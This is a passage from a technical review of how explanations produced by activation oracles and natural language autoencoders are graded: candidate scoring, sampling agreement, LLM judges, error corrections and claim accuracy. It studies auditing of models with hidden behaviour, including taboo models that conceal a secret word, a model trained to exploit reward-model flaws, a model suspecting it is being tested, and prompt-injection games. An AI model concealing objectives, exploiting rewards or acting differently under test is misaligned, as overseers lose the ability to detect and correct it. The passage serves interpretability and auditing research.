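| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Scores of the 20 candidates | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

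Candidate scoring had the highest accuracy and AUC on every oracle. Luck explains little of the gain in accuracy. The Qwen3-8B oracle got 41 per cent right in free text, and candidate scoring added 23 points to that, while random guesses among 20 words on the remaining 59 per cent would have added about 3.

Most of the gain came from answers that did not name a candidate. At least 98 per cent of the wrong free-text answers contained none of the 20 words. The oracle instead wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", or wrote nothing. Candidate scoring found the right word in a third to a half of these cases. Torrielli and colleagues explain that generic words take up probability in free text, and that scoring only a list of candidates excludes them. The activation had influenced the oracle's probabilities, but not enough to make the secret word the most probable answer in free text.

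They also used the list to grade free text, taking the first of the 20 words to appear in the output as the answer. If the correct word were "moon", the made-up explanation "Possible words are sun, star, moon, ship and snow" would be marked correct, because "sun" and "star" are not on their list.

The confidence numbers that the oracles stated did not help tell right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle gave 100 per cent almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. The label probabilities were somewhat informative, even though "very high" was the most likely label for nearly every answer. Answer probabilities were also informative for the oracles that always said "No".

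A method can have a low ECE without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. For example, a method that always reports the oracle's overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of about zero, but it gives every answer the same score. Torrielli and colleagues used labelled data to rescale the Qwen3-8B oracle's stated confidences, which reduced its ECE from 0.58 to 0.01. The confidences remained useless for choosing between answers because rescaling does not change how the answers are ranked.

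These results come from only twenty words, and some words were much easier than others. With repeated sampling, the Qwen3-8B oracle found "moon" 83 per cent of the time and "rock" 12 per cent. But when the researchers redrew the set of words at random 1,000 times, candidate scoring kept its lead in AUC every time.

### Sampling the same question repeatedly

In consensus sampling, the grader randomly samples several answers to the same question and keeps an answer only if enough samples agree. This requires neither a fixed list of answer options nor access to the answer probabilities.

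Bauer and colleagues tried this on taboo models with ten samples per item. Without a filter, 46.6 per cent of the answers were correct. When they kept only items where at least eight of the ten samples agreed, 19.4 per cent of the items remained, and 94.3 per cent of those answers were correct. Out of 1,000 items, an auditor would keep 194 answers, about 183 of them right and 11 wrong. The filter removes nearly all the errors but also discards roughly 280 items that the oracle would have answered correctly, so it suits an auditor who needs a few reliable leads but not one who has to catch everything.

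Agreement does not guarantee truth, because a verbalizer can repeat the same mistake. Jo put the open question to the oracle at five neighbouring tokens in each of 16 replies, and in 10 of those replies it gave no answer at four or all five tokens. Agreement also depends on the temperature, which sets how random the samples are. At a temperature of 0.3, the samples from the Gemma-2-9B oracle were so alike that agreement greatly overstated its accuracy, with an ECE of 0.61. At 1.75 the ECE was 0.04, while accuracy barely changed. Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a suitable temperature.

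### What the options give away

A list of answer options supplies part of the information needed to identify the correct answer. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely nouns takes about 10 bits. A list of 20 nouns that includes the correct one supplies 5.6 of them, so the verbalizer only has to add the remaining 4.3. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit.

The options can also let a model guess the right answer without the activation. Jakkli and colleagues gave an oracle four possible reasons why a target model was about to change its line of reasoning. The oracle scored 66 per cent on 15 questions, where chance is 25 per cent. But a language model that saw only the words at that point, such as "Wait", scored 47 per cent.

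Scores with fixed options may not predict how well a verbalizer answers open questions. Changing the learning rate (the size of the training steps) sometimes made Karvonen and colleagues' Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle better at yes-or-no questions and worse at open ones, or the reverse. A developer who tunes an oracle on the easier yes-or-no format could make it less useful for exploration.

Candidate scoring returns one of the listed words, with probabilities that add up to 1, even if the true answer isn't on the list. An investigator may have no idea what to list. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they can hardly imagine a question that would have led them to discover that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian.

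Torrielli and colleagues consider this case the most important for auditing, because someone looking for a hidden objective does not know it in advance. They suggest letting the oracle answer freely, ranking its answers by agreement or by the probability of the written word, and checking the top ones by hand.

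## Language-model judges that compare an explanation with a known answer

Researchers usually grade open answers, whatever their wording, with an LLM judge, another language model that compares each answer with the reference answer and decides whether the two agree. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a judge that will accept "the FBI" and "F.B.I." when the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". A string comparison rejects both unless the researcher listed them in advance. A judge can also recognize "Earth's natural satellite" as the moon. But the same ability to interpret text can lead a judge to read the right answer into a text that doesn't contain it.

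### How a judge produces a grade

The judge is normally a general-purpose chat model with no special training in grading. The researcher writes a prompt template with placeholders for the explanation and, depending on the test, the question, the reference answer or the source text. The template also contains the grading rules, called a rubric, and specifies the verdict's format. A program fills in the template for each explanation, sends the resulting prompt to the judge and converts the reply into a number.

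The simplest verdict is yes or no. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used such verdicts to grade 4.7 million NLA explanations. They wanted to find the tokens of a conversation where an explanation is most likely to mention a threat, such as a hidden instruction or a concealed word. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, received one explanation and one question and had to answer in a single word. The program counted any reply beginning with "y" as a yes and any other reply as a no. For taboo models, the question contained the secret word, and the judge had to decide whether the explanation would "reveal, hint at, name, or relate to" it.

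Other judges score answers on a scale. Bauer and colleagues asked oracles why a target model was about to change its line of reasoning, and had a judge score each answer out of five. The original oracle averaged 1.26 when it received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. Yes-or-no grading might not have shown this improvement, since most answers were still poor.

Researchers can also use a threshold to turn scores back into a yes or no. In one test by Bazzani and Mossing, the target model invents information because a tool it needs is broken. The judge scores from 0 to 10 how clearly an NLA explanation indicates the invention, and a score of 7 or more counts as a success. The threshold is arbitrary, but only about 1 per cent of explanations reached it when the researchers ran the test on transcripts without any invention.

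A good rubric settles borderline cases in advance. In another of their tests, Bazzani and Mossing add a vector for some concept to the target model's activations, and the judge decides whether the explanation is about that concept. Their rubric accepts synonyms and close variants but rejects a single incidental use of a common word in an unrelated sense, which a keyword search would count. The judge in this test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused to grade about 4 per cent of the explanations, so they had a newer model grade those. Counting the judge's refusals as "no" would lower the score of a verbalizer that writes about sensitive subjects.

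To check a judge, people grade a sample of the same explanations without seeing its verdicts. Two numbers then describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of right explanations that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong explanations that it accepts. Many papers report only the overall agreement between the judge and people, which can be high by chance. If 90 per cent of explanations are wrong, a judge that rejects everything agrees with people 90 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

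κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement two graders would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of acceptance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

### How well judges agree with people

Most of the evidence on these judges comes from ordinary question answering. *ListQA* (2026) tests models on questions whose answers are lists. People labelled 3,313 list items from three models as correct or incorrect. The judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with them on 92.8 per cent of items, with a kappa of 0.793, which implies a chance agreement of about 65 per cent. It agreed with people more often than a rule that accepted any item with enough word overlap. The judge was slightly too strict, so judges are not always lenient, at least when the answers are short and specific.

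People also disagree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with human graders on 1,994 items, each graded by three people. The average kappa between two people was 0.801. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 0.792, and 27 of the 54 judges made the top tier, so a good judge disagrees with people about as often as they disagree with each other.

In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), where the answer to each question is a phrase from a given passage, exact match and token F1 both correlated less with human grades than any of three language-model judges did, including one with only 7 billion parameters. In some cases the correlation for exact match could not be computed, because none of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B matched the reference exactly and every score was zero.

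The gap between overlap scores and LLM judges is smaller when the answers are mostly names. *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, found that system averages on text questions correlated above 0.85 with human grades for overlap scores such as chrF and ROUGE-L, and above 0.95 in most conditions for a Llama 3.3 70B judge. For individual answers, the correlation between judges and people was about 0.6 to 0.8. Errors on single answers largely cancel out in an average, provided that the judge makes similar errors for every system. Judges are therefore more reliable for comparing verbalizers than for auditing a single explanation.

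Agreement also falls as the text becomes more open-ended. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that report correlations between judges and medical experts. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, and the lowest mostly came from open-ended counselling and from clinical text graded on several qualities. NLA explanations are probably closer to these harder cases than to list items, because they make many loosely connected claims. Even a high correlation would not prove that the individual grades are right, because a judge that scores every explanation one point higher than people do would still correlate perfectly with them.

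### Why judges accept too much

Suppose a taboo model hides the word "moon" and a verbalizer writes "a word for something people see in the sky". A reader who doesn't know the answer might think of the sun, a star, a cloud or a bird. A judge with "moon" in its prompt only has to check that the description fits. Vaguer descriptions fit more answers, so a judge that accepts any description that fits will favor vague ones.

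One remedy is to withhold the answer from the judge. In Bazzani and Mossing's version of the taboo test, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the explanation and makes three guesses at the secret word, and a program checks whether any is correct. A judge that hasn't been told the word is "moon" has no reason to read it into a vague explanation.

A capable judge can also infer an answer that the explanation doesn't state. Bazzani and Mossing test whether NLA explanations reveal the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. NLAs sometimes quote the source text, and Opus 4.8 is much better than the target model, Qwen3-8B, at recognizing a writer's native language from the essay itself. The judge could therefore work out the answer from a long enough quotation, even if the verbalizer never mentioned it. Their prompt makes the judge list the claims that the explanation commits to and mark each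 as explicit or implied. It also includes a rule for quotations and forbids the judge to reconcile conflicting claims. Without that last instruction, a helpful model might combine "Korean or perhaps Japanese" in one sentence with "East Asian, likely Japanese" in another into a firm answer that neither sentence gives.

The most lenient kind of judge only has to decide whether a description is plausible. Bazzani and Mossing use one on 4,913 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Qwen3-8B has to answer each problem without writing any working, so all of its reasoning takes place in its activations. The NLA takes the activation just before the answer and writes five explanations. Opus 4.8 then receives the problem, Qwen's answer, the correct answer and one of the explanations, and rates whether the explanation contains a plausible description of how Qwen solved the problem, such as "using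 Vieta's formula". The reported score, pass@5, is the share of problems for which at least one of the five explanations passes.

Nobody knows how Qwen solved these problems, so there is no reference answer for the method. Vieta's formula, which relates the coefficients of a polynomial to its roots, is a plausible method for many polynomial problems, whether or not Qwen used it. An NLA could therefore score well by recognizing the type of problem and naming a standard technique. Five tries also make a lucky match more likely. If each explanation has an independent 20 per cent chance of matching, the chance that at least one of the five matches is 67 per cent. Bazzani and Mossing call the test a simple proxy and use it mainly to compare versions of an NLA. The test can support that comparison if all the versions are equally good at lucky guesses, but the score doesn't measure the share of problems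 for which the NLA revealed Qwen's reasoning.

A judge may also follow its rubric correctly and still accept the wrong explanations. Torrielli and colleagues used conversations from Tensor Trust, a game in which players try to trick a model into giving up an access code. The judge had to decide whether an explanation indicated that the model was obeying an instruction from its input instead of doing its own task. It answered yes for between 68 and 86 per cent of explanations, depending on the target model, and did so less often when the attack had succeeded than when it had failed. This happened because the model's own prompt tells it to protect the code, so a model that was doing its job was also following an instruction. A more precise question might fix this problem, but using a better judge would not.

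The taboo question Torrielli and colleagues used could have caused a similar problem, because it accepted anything related to the secret word. They checked this by also searching the explanations for the word itself. The twelve taboo models were copies of four open models, and each copy hid the word "moon", "ship" or "snow".

| Target model | Judge says yes | Explanation contains the word |
|---|---|---|
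| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 19.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27.6% | 25.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30.0% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.2% | 14.3% |

The judge accepted 98 per cent of the explanations that contained the word, and 88 to 93 per cent of those it accepted did contain it. The other accepted explanations may describe the word well without using it, or the judge may have been too lenient. No person graded a sample, and Torrielli and colleagues leave human review and a second judge to future work. But even if all the acceptances without the word were mistakes, the rates would fall by less than four percentage points. The broad question had little effect on the rates here because the NLAs usually named the word when they conveyed anything about it. If a verbalizer mostly hinted at the word, the score would depend much more on the judge.

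### Length, order and family resemblance

A judge's verdict can depend on features unrelated to correctness. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) names response length and style as two of them but doesn't estimate the size of their effects. Length matters when comparing verbalizers because an oracle may answer in five words while an NLA writes a hundred. A longer explanation contains more claims, so the judge has more chances to find one that fits the answer. A researcher can test whether length affects the grades by adding irrelevant but harmless sentences to the shorter explanations. Cutting all explanations to the same length would be unfair, since it may remove the right claim.

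The order of the explanations can matter when a judge sees several at once. Researchers can measure this effect by repeating each comparison with the order reversed and counting how often the verdict changes. Bazzani and Mossing shuffle the explanations when their judge scores several of the same activation together. Judges that grade one explanation at a time don't have this problem.

A third concern is that judges may prefer text from themselves or from related models. This matters for verbalizer research because models from the same company are often used at several stages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train their NLAs on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, then grade the explanations with other Claude models. In one experiment, Bazzani and Mossing use Opus 4.8 both to reward an NLA for accurate claims during training and to measure the accuracy of its claims afterwards. Part of the gain could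 come from the NLA learning which errors Opus 4.8 misses. Grading the same explanations with an unrelated judge would help rule this out.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives indirect evidence on whether judges favor models from their own family. Two judges graded answers to exam questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, was related to Gemma 3, and the other, Mistral Large, was related to neither model. In biology, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points better than Qwen, but the Gemma judge put it 11.5 points behind and the Mistral judge put it 12.7 points behind. In mathematics, the two models were almost equal, but the judges put Gemma 3 behind by 3.8 and 4.6 points. In each subject, the Gemma judge rated Gemma 3 about one point higher relative to Qwen than the Mistral judge did, which is well within the uncertainty, and still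 rated it too low. This is only one pair of models, but the errors that both judges shared were much larger than any family preference.

### Tests of judges on verbalizer output

The best-known validation figure for NLAs comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work on whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. Their grader had to accept explanations that refer directly to a test, such as "this is a safety evaluation context", and reject those that only describe a task's format or subject, such as "Indian chemistry exam format". They found this distinction hard to put into a prompt. Two of the researchers then graded 186 explanations by hand, and the grader's labels matched theirs on 97 per cent, leaving about six disagreements.

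How much the six errors matter depends on whether they are false negatives or false positives. If only 20 of the 186 explanations really referred to a test and the grader missed six of those, its sensitivity would be 70 per cent. The false-positive rate matters even more in this study, because the researchers graded 50 explanations from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if the grader accepted any of them. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and independent errors, they would wrongly flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent, of ordinary transcripts.

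The study's control group suggests that the false-positive rate was much lower. Among 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding work, the grader flagged only two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Even if both were counted as errors, the false-positive rate per explanation would be below 0.1 per cent. This is stronger support for the grader than the 97 per cent figure, although it does not measure how many real cases the grader missed.

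Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a judge to grade whole reports. They had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the models that score responses during training. The agent succeeded if its report showed that Haiku had learned about these flaws as a documented phenomenon. An earlier study's grader scored reports too low when they established this from Haiku's activations rather than its training data, so the researchers added a clause to the rubric. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, matched their grades. They then used the rubric unchanged for every run.

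The new clause was reasonable, since a report can be right whatever kind of evidence it uses. But it raises the scores of agents with tools for reading activations, including the NLA being tested. The researchers also changed the rubric until the judge's grades matched the hand grades on the 22 reports, so that match isn't an independent measure of the judge's accuracy. A second batch of hand-graded reports, set aside until the rubric was final, would have provided one.

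Bauer and colleagues are more pessimistic about LLM judges, which they describe as noisy on open-ended oracle answers. They found it hard to get a judge to label answers correctly as "good" or "bad", even with an explicit rubric. When they tried to train an oracle with such a judge, they rewarded answers that were specific, insightful, in line with the question and not obviously wrong. They also rewarded answers for changing when the activations came from a different context. Some test scores rose and others fell. They see the judge as the main obstacle to this kind of training and recommend reading the outputs by hand.

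Their experience doesn't contradict the 97 per cent agreement, because the tasks differ. A judge can check whether an explanation mentions a test by reading the text, but there is no agreed standard for "meaningful insight", and the judge may not know enough about the target model to tell whether an answer adds any. High agreement on one rubric is therefore no reason to trust the same judge with another.

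A judge that finds nothing may have missed something. Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, tested for this with explanations of models that had answered opinion questions after a user stated a view. The user's view had changed the model's answer in some cases but not in others. The judge received 40 pairs of explanations, with one of each kind in every pair, and had to pick the one where the model had been swayed. It did very well when Sood added a sentence to that explanation naming the influence. It did much worse when it received only a list of words that tend to distinguish the two kinds, and worse still with neither.

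Sood then planted a word in every swayed explanation. The word appeared in none of the others, so a judge that noticed it would, by Sood's account, score perfectly. The judge picked the right explanation 43.0 per cent of the time for an NLA trained on a Qwen model and 70.5 per cent for one trained on a Gemma model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Sood concluded that a judge's failure to find a signal doesn't mean the signal is absent, and used simple word-based classifiers for the rest of the study.

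The conclusion is right, but the planted word may be an unfair test, and Sood acknowledges that the set-up could be at fault. A judge might detect an unfamiliar word in one of two explanations but be unable to identify which kind of explanation it marks. A classifier learns this from labelled examples, while a judge without examples can only use the meaning of the text. The sentence that named the influence was therefore a better test of whether the judge could tell the two kinds apart.

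*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a stronger check of this type. A judge had to tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones, using only NLA explanations. It scored 0.615, where a judge without useful information would score 0.563. The study expresses this as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor) = (0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) ≈ 12%

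When the same judge read the conversation itself, the gain was 99.7 per cent. With paraphrased accounts, which prevent the judge from just matching words, the gain was 91.8 per cent from the conversation and 12.5 per cent from the explanations. So the judge could do the task, but the explanations limited its performance. They may have lacked the information or expressed it too obscurely for the judge to use.

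### Correcting for known errors

If people have measured a judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, a researcher can correct the score. Let t be the true share of right explanations, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The judge accepts a share s of the right explanations and a share f of the wrong ones, so the rate it reports is

r = s · t + f · (1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (r − f) / (s − f)

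or, in words, true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate). Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. It only makes sense if s is greater than f, meaning that the judge accepts right explanations more often than wrong ones.

Uncorrected scores are especially misleading when most explanations are wrong, as is common with verbalizers. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, which overestimates accuracy whenever the true accuracy is below 75 per cent. If a verbalizer were right only 5 per cent of the time, this judge would put its accuracy at 33 per cent.

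The judge's errors can also reverse a ranking if they differ between methods. Suppose method X gives crisp answers and is right 60 per cent of the time, while method Y gives vague answers and is right 50 per cent of the time. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 for both, but it accepts 10 per cent of X's wrong answers and 40 per cent of Y's, because vague answers are easier to read as correct. The table shows the results for 100 answers from each method.

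| | X (crisp) | Y (vague) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 50 |
| Right answers the judge accepts | 57 | 47.5 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 4 | 20 |
| Rate the judge reports | 61% | 67.5% |
| Corrected rate | (0.61 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 60% | (0.675 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 50% |

The judge puts Y ahead by 6.5 points, and the correction restores X's lead of 10 points. The correction works only because it uses a separate false-positive rate for each method. If the researcher had pooled the hand-graded answers and used the average rate of 0.25 for both, the corrected scores would have been 51 per cent for X and 61 per cent for Y, which would have widened Y's mistaken lead from 6.5 points to 10.

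Fiedler found the same pattern in the biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points ahead of Qwen 2.5, but the Mistral judge scored it 12.7 points behind. Correcting for the judge's errors with shared error rates widened the gap to 33 points. Using separate error rates reduced it to 0.2 points, but the uncertainty interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful. For Gemma 3's answers, the judge's sensitivity exceeded its false-positive rate by only 0.09. The correction divides by this difference, which magnifies every error in the estimates more than tenfold.

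A more stable method, PPI++, starts from the accuracy that people found in the hand-graded sample. It then adjusts this figure by part of the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the full set and on that sample. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks and the result depends mainly on the human grades. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, about three times the true lead.

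Hand grading is the main cost of any correction. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. If the judge has graded so many explanations that r is known almost exactly, the standard error of the corrected rate is

SE = √[ (1 − t)² · f(1 − f) / m₀ + t² · s(1 − s) / m₁ ] / (s − f)

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right explanations that people graded. In the example, 50 of each per method would give a standard error of about 3 points for X and 7 points for Y. The 95 per cent interval around X's lead of 10 points would then be about ±15 points, so the researcher still couldn't be sure that X was better. That would take a little over 200 hand-graded explanations per method.

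In this case the judge adds nothing, since having people grade 100 random explanations from each method would give an interval of about ±14 points without it. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot responses is better. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat human votes alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. A judge is therefore most useful for narrow questions where it rarely errs, but a careful matching rule might also be enough for those questions.

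No correction can fix the results of a judge that never recognizes some kind of case. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that judges monitoring AI agents in customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. If such a judge reports no failures, the true rate could be almost anything, and only human grading can narrow it down. The same applies when an auditor's judge reports that none of a thousand explanations mentions a hidden goal.

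### Grading the four explanations

The four constructed explanations of the taboo model that hides "moon" would get different grades under different rubrics. (A) names the word, (B) describes it as Earth's natural satellite, (C) lists sun, star, moon, ship and snow, and (D) mentions only a word game with a hidden common noun. The table shows the grade a judge should give if it knows the answer and follows each rubric literally.

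| Accept the explanation if it ... | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives "moon", or a description that fits nothing else, as its only answer | yes | yes | no | no |
| names or relates to "moon" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| is plausible for a model that hides "moon" | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All three rubrics accept (B), which every string rule missed. The second rubric is close to the question Torrielli and colleagues used. It gives (C) full credit despite its four wrong candidates. Under the third rubric, a verbalizer that wrote (D) for every activation would score 100 per cent on all twenty taboo models.

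Bazzani and Mossing's judge, which guesses three words without knowing the answer, would get (A) and (B) right and almost certainly fail on (D). Its grade for (C) would depend on how it chose among the five candidates. If it chose three at random, it would include "moon" 60 per cent of the time, but if it copied the first three, it would always succeed, because "moon" is third on the list.

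## Checking an explanation claim by claim, and the problem of vagueness

An NLA explanation usually makes about a dozen claims about genre, topic, names and likely next words, so no single reference answer covers all of it. Researchers can check each claim against the source text and report the share that the text supports. This catches invented details that a judge asked only one question would ignore. But the score doesn't penalize omissions, so a verbalizer can score well by making few claims or vague ones.

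### Splitting, labelling and counting

Lek and colleagues adapted their procedure from FActScore and VeriScore, two methods for checking the facts in long texts written by language models. An LLM judge receives the explanation and the source text up to the point where the researchers took the activation. The judge splits the explanation into atomic claims, statements that can be right or wrong on their own. For example, "a recipe for Indian lentil soup" contains three claims: the text is a recipe, the dish is lentil soup, and the soup is Indian.

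The judge labels a claim "supported" if the source text states or reasonably implies it, "contradicted" if the two are incompatible, and "unsupported" if the text gives no basis for it. For the first two labels it must quote the relevant passage, which makes the verdict easy to check. If S, C and U are the numbers of supported, contradicted and unsupported claims, then

assertion risk = (C + U) / (S + C + U)

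A second measure, confabulated token coverage, is the share of the explanation's tokens that belong to contradicted or unsupported claims. A long false quotation therefore counts for more than a single wrong word. A fourth label, "not assessed", applies to predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation. Neither measure counts these as errors.

Bazzani and Mossing use a measure called claim accuracy. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, sorts the claims into those about the text, those about what comes next and those that nobody can check. It grades only the first group, and

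claim accuracy = correct / (correct + incorrect)

The two measures can disagree about claims that the text doesn't settle. Suppose an explanation makes ten claims. The source text supports three, contradicts two and leaves three open. The other two describe the model's thinking, so neither measure counts them. The assertion risk is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. If the judge for claim accuracy treats the three open claims as uncheckable, the error rate is 2/5, or 40 per cent. If it marks them incorrect, the error rate is also 62.5 per cent. Some invented details are easy to classify. For example, "the text mentions a king" is false if no king appears. "The author is a retired teacher" is harder to classify because the text may not contain any evidence either way. Error rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

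The way a judge splits the text also affects the result. The explanation of the Jonn Hart sentence gave three wrong names but correctly conveyed that the sentence reveals someone's real name. A judge finds three errors in four claims if it extracts that correct point separately, but three in three if it extracts only the names. Both measures also give every claim equal weight. Explanations often end by quoting the last token of the source text, and getting that token right counts as much as getting the topic right.

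### How often the claims are wrong

Lek and colleagues applied their measures to the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models, using 1,344 source texts from twelve datasets.

| Target model | Assertion risk | Confabulated token coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% |

Even in the best case, about three in four assessed claims had no support in the source text, and these claims took up more than half of the explanation. The figures come from a single automated judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but it would have to be wrong very often to change the overall conclusion.

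The errors are more common in specific claims than in thematic ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims, judge them and record how specific they were. For a passage about Korean history, a thematic claim might be that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty. A more specific claim might name King Jungjong, and the most specific ones give details such as exact quotations. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of thematic claims were judged plausible, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named entities and 24 per cent of claims about details.

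The false claims were usually related to the text. One was that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle of the Joseon dynasty. This is likely because a single activation holds the gist of a text better than its details, and the verbalizer fills in the rest. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained simple classifiers to read information from Qwen2.5-7B's activations and found that they were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the gist.

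Repetition is another clue to whether a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained each of the last ten tokens of a text and, for each claim in the final explanation, counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated it. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. When reading explanations, they therefore give more weight to themes and to claims that persist across tokens. These two clues may overlap, because a text's theme changes little over ten tokens, so thematic claims are likely to recur, and they are more often true anyway. Testing whether repetition adds any information would require comparing recurring and non-recurring claims of equal specificity.

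### Whether training makes the claims less accurate

In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat over further training. They had thought that more training might reduce confabulation, because NLA training rewards good reconstruction, and deleting true claims harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones.

In later work, Lek and colleagues used the same method to train new NLAs for three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. Assertion risk and token coverage rose by up to 11 percentage points as reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and had Claude Opus 4.8 score each claim from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 21 per cent after the warm start (the initial training on summaries written by another model) to 7.6 per cent at the end of training.

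Different ways of counting probably explain only part of the disagreement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted verifiably false claims, whereas assertion risk also counts unsupported ones. If training replaced true claims with unsupported ones, only assertion risk would be sure to rise. But Zhang and Turner told their judge to skip any claim whose truth it could not determine, and still found a large drop. Their judge also gave nonsensical claims a zero, and the writing in NLA explanations gets worse during training, so part of that drop may reflect garbled sentences instead of invented facts.

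The choice of target model may matter more. The new NLAs were for models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and among the released NLAs, those for the two largest models had the lowest assertion risk. Training details also matter. Lek and colleagues' own NLA for Qwen2.5-7B ended at 83.7 per cent, nine points below the released NLA for the same model. The two NLAs were trained on different texts, among other differences.

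The summaries used in the warm start can have a large effect. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. Its claims scored 0.08 per cent after the warm start and only 0.7 per cent at the end of training. The amount of training seems a less likely explanation, because the Claude NLAs improved more at reconstruction after their warm start than Zhang and Turner's NLA did.

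A verbalizer's error rate may rise because it is making more specific claims, even if it reads activations as well as before. Suppose that themes are right 64 per cent of the time and details 24 per cent. An explanation with equal numbers of each would be 44 per cent accurate. If three-quarters of its claims were details, and accuracy on each kind stayed the same, it would be only 34 per cent accurate. Lek and colleagues did find that the explanations came to carry more information specific to their source texts while assertion risk rose. Tracking themes and details separately during training would show how much of the rise comes from the shift towards details.

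Lek and colleagues reduced the errors by changing the reward. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward when its text helps remove the noise. The final assertion risk was between 61 and 73 per cent on the three models, compared with 78 to 84 per cent under the usual reward. Assertion risk alone can't rule out that the text became vaguer, but a reader model could answer about as many questions from these explanations as from the usual ones, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from vagueness.

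### Why vague explanations score well

Claim accuracy is a form of precision, the share of an explanation's claims that are right. Precision is usually paired with recall, the share of the relevant facts that the explanation includes. Calculating recall requires a list of everything the explanation should have mentioned, and nobody has such a list for an activation. The source text is not a good substitute, because an activation holds only some of its contents and may also hold plans and inferences that are not in the text.

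If the score doesn't measure recall, a verbalizer can improve it by leaving claims out. At the rates for the Opus 4.6 NLA, an explanation with three thematic claims, three named entities and four details would on average get 1.9 of the themes, 0.8 of the entities and 1.0 of the details right, an accuracy of about 37 per cent. If the verbalizer wrote only the three themes, accuracy would rise to 64 per cent, but the number of true claims would fall from 3.7 to 1.9. A verbalizer that described every activation as coming from "a written text" would score 100 per cent.

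Copying the source text would also give a perfect score. Bazzani and Mossing tested an NLA that receives activations from twelve consecutive tokens instead of one. The longest word-for-word overlap between its explanations and the source text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. Accurate quotations count as supported claims, but they only repeat what the researcher could already read.

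Vague answers are common in practice. Jakkli and colleagues collected 77 answers from an activation oracle about a model's reasoning on problems in geometry, physics, logic and other fields. Claude Opus classified 38 of them (49.4 per cent) as vague or generic, though with so small a sample the true share could be roughly ten percentage points higher or lower. The researchers complained that such answers were often impossible to disprove, or "kind of" correct without giving insight. Many of them would pass a claim-by-claim check. In another experiment, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to change its line of reasoning. The researchers required answers to be both correct and specific, and only about 10 per cent qualified.

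### Scoring vagueness separately

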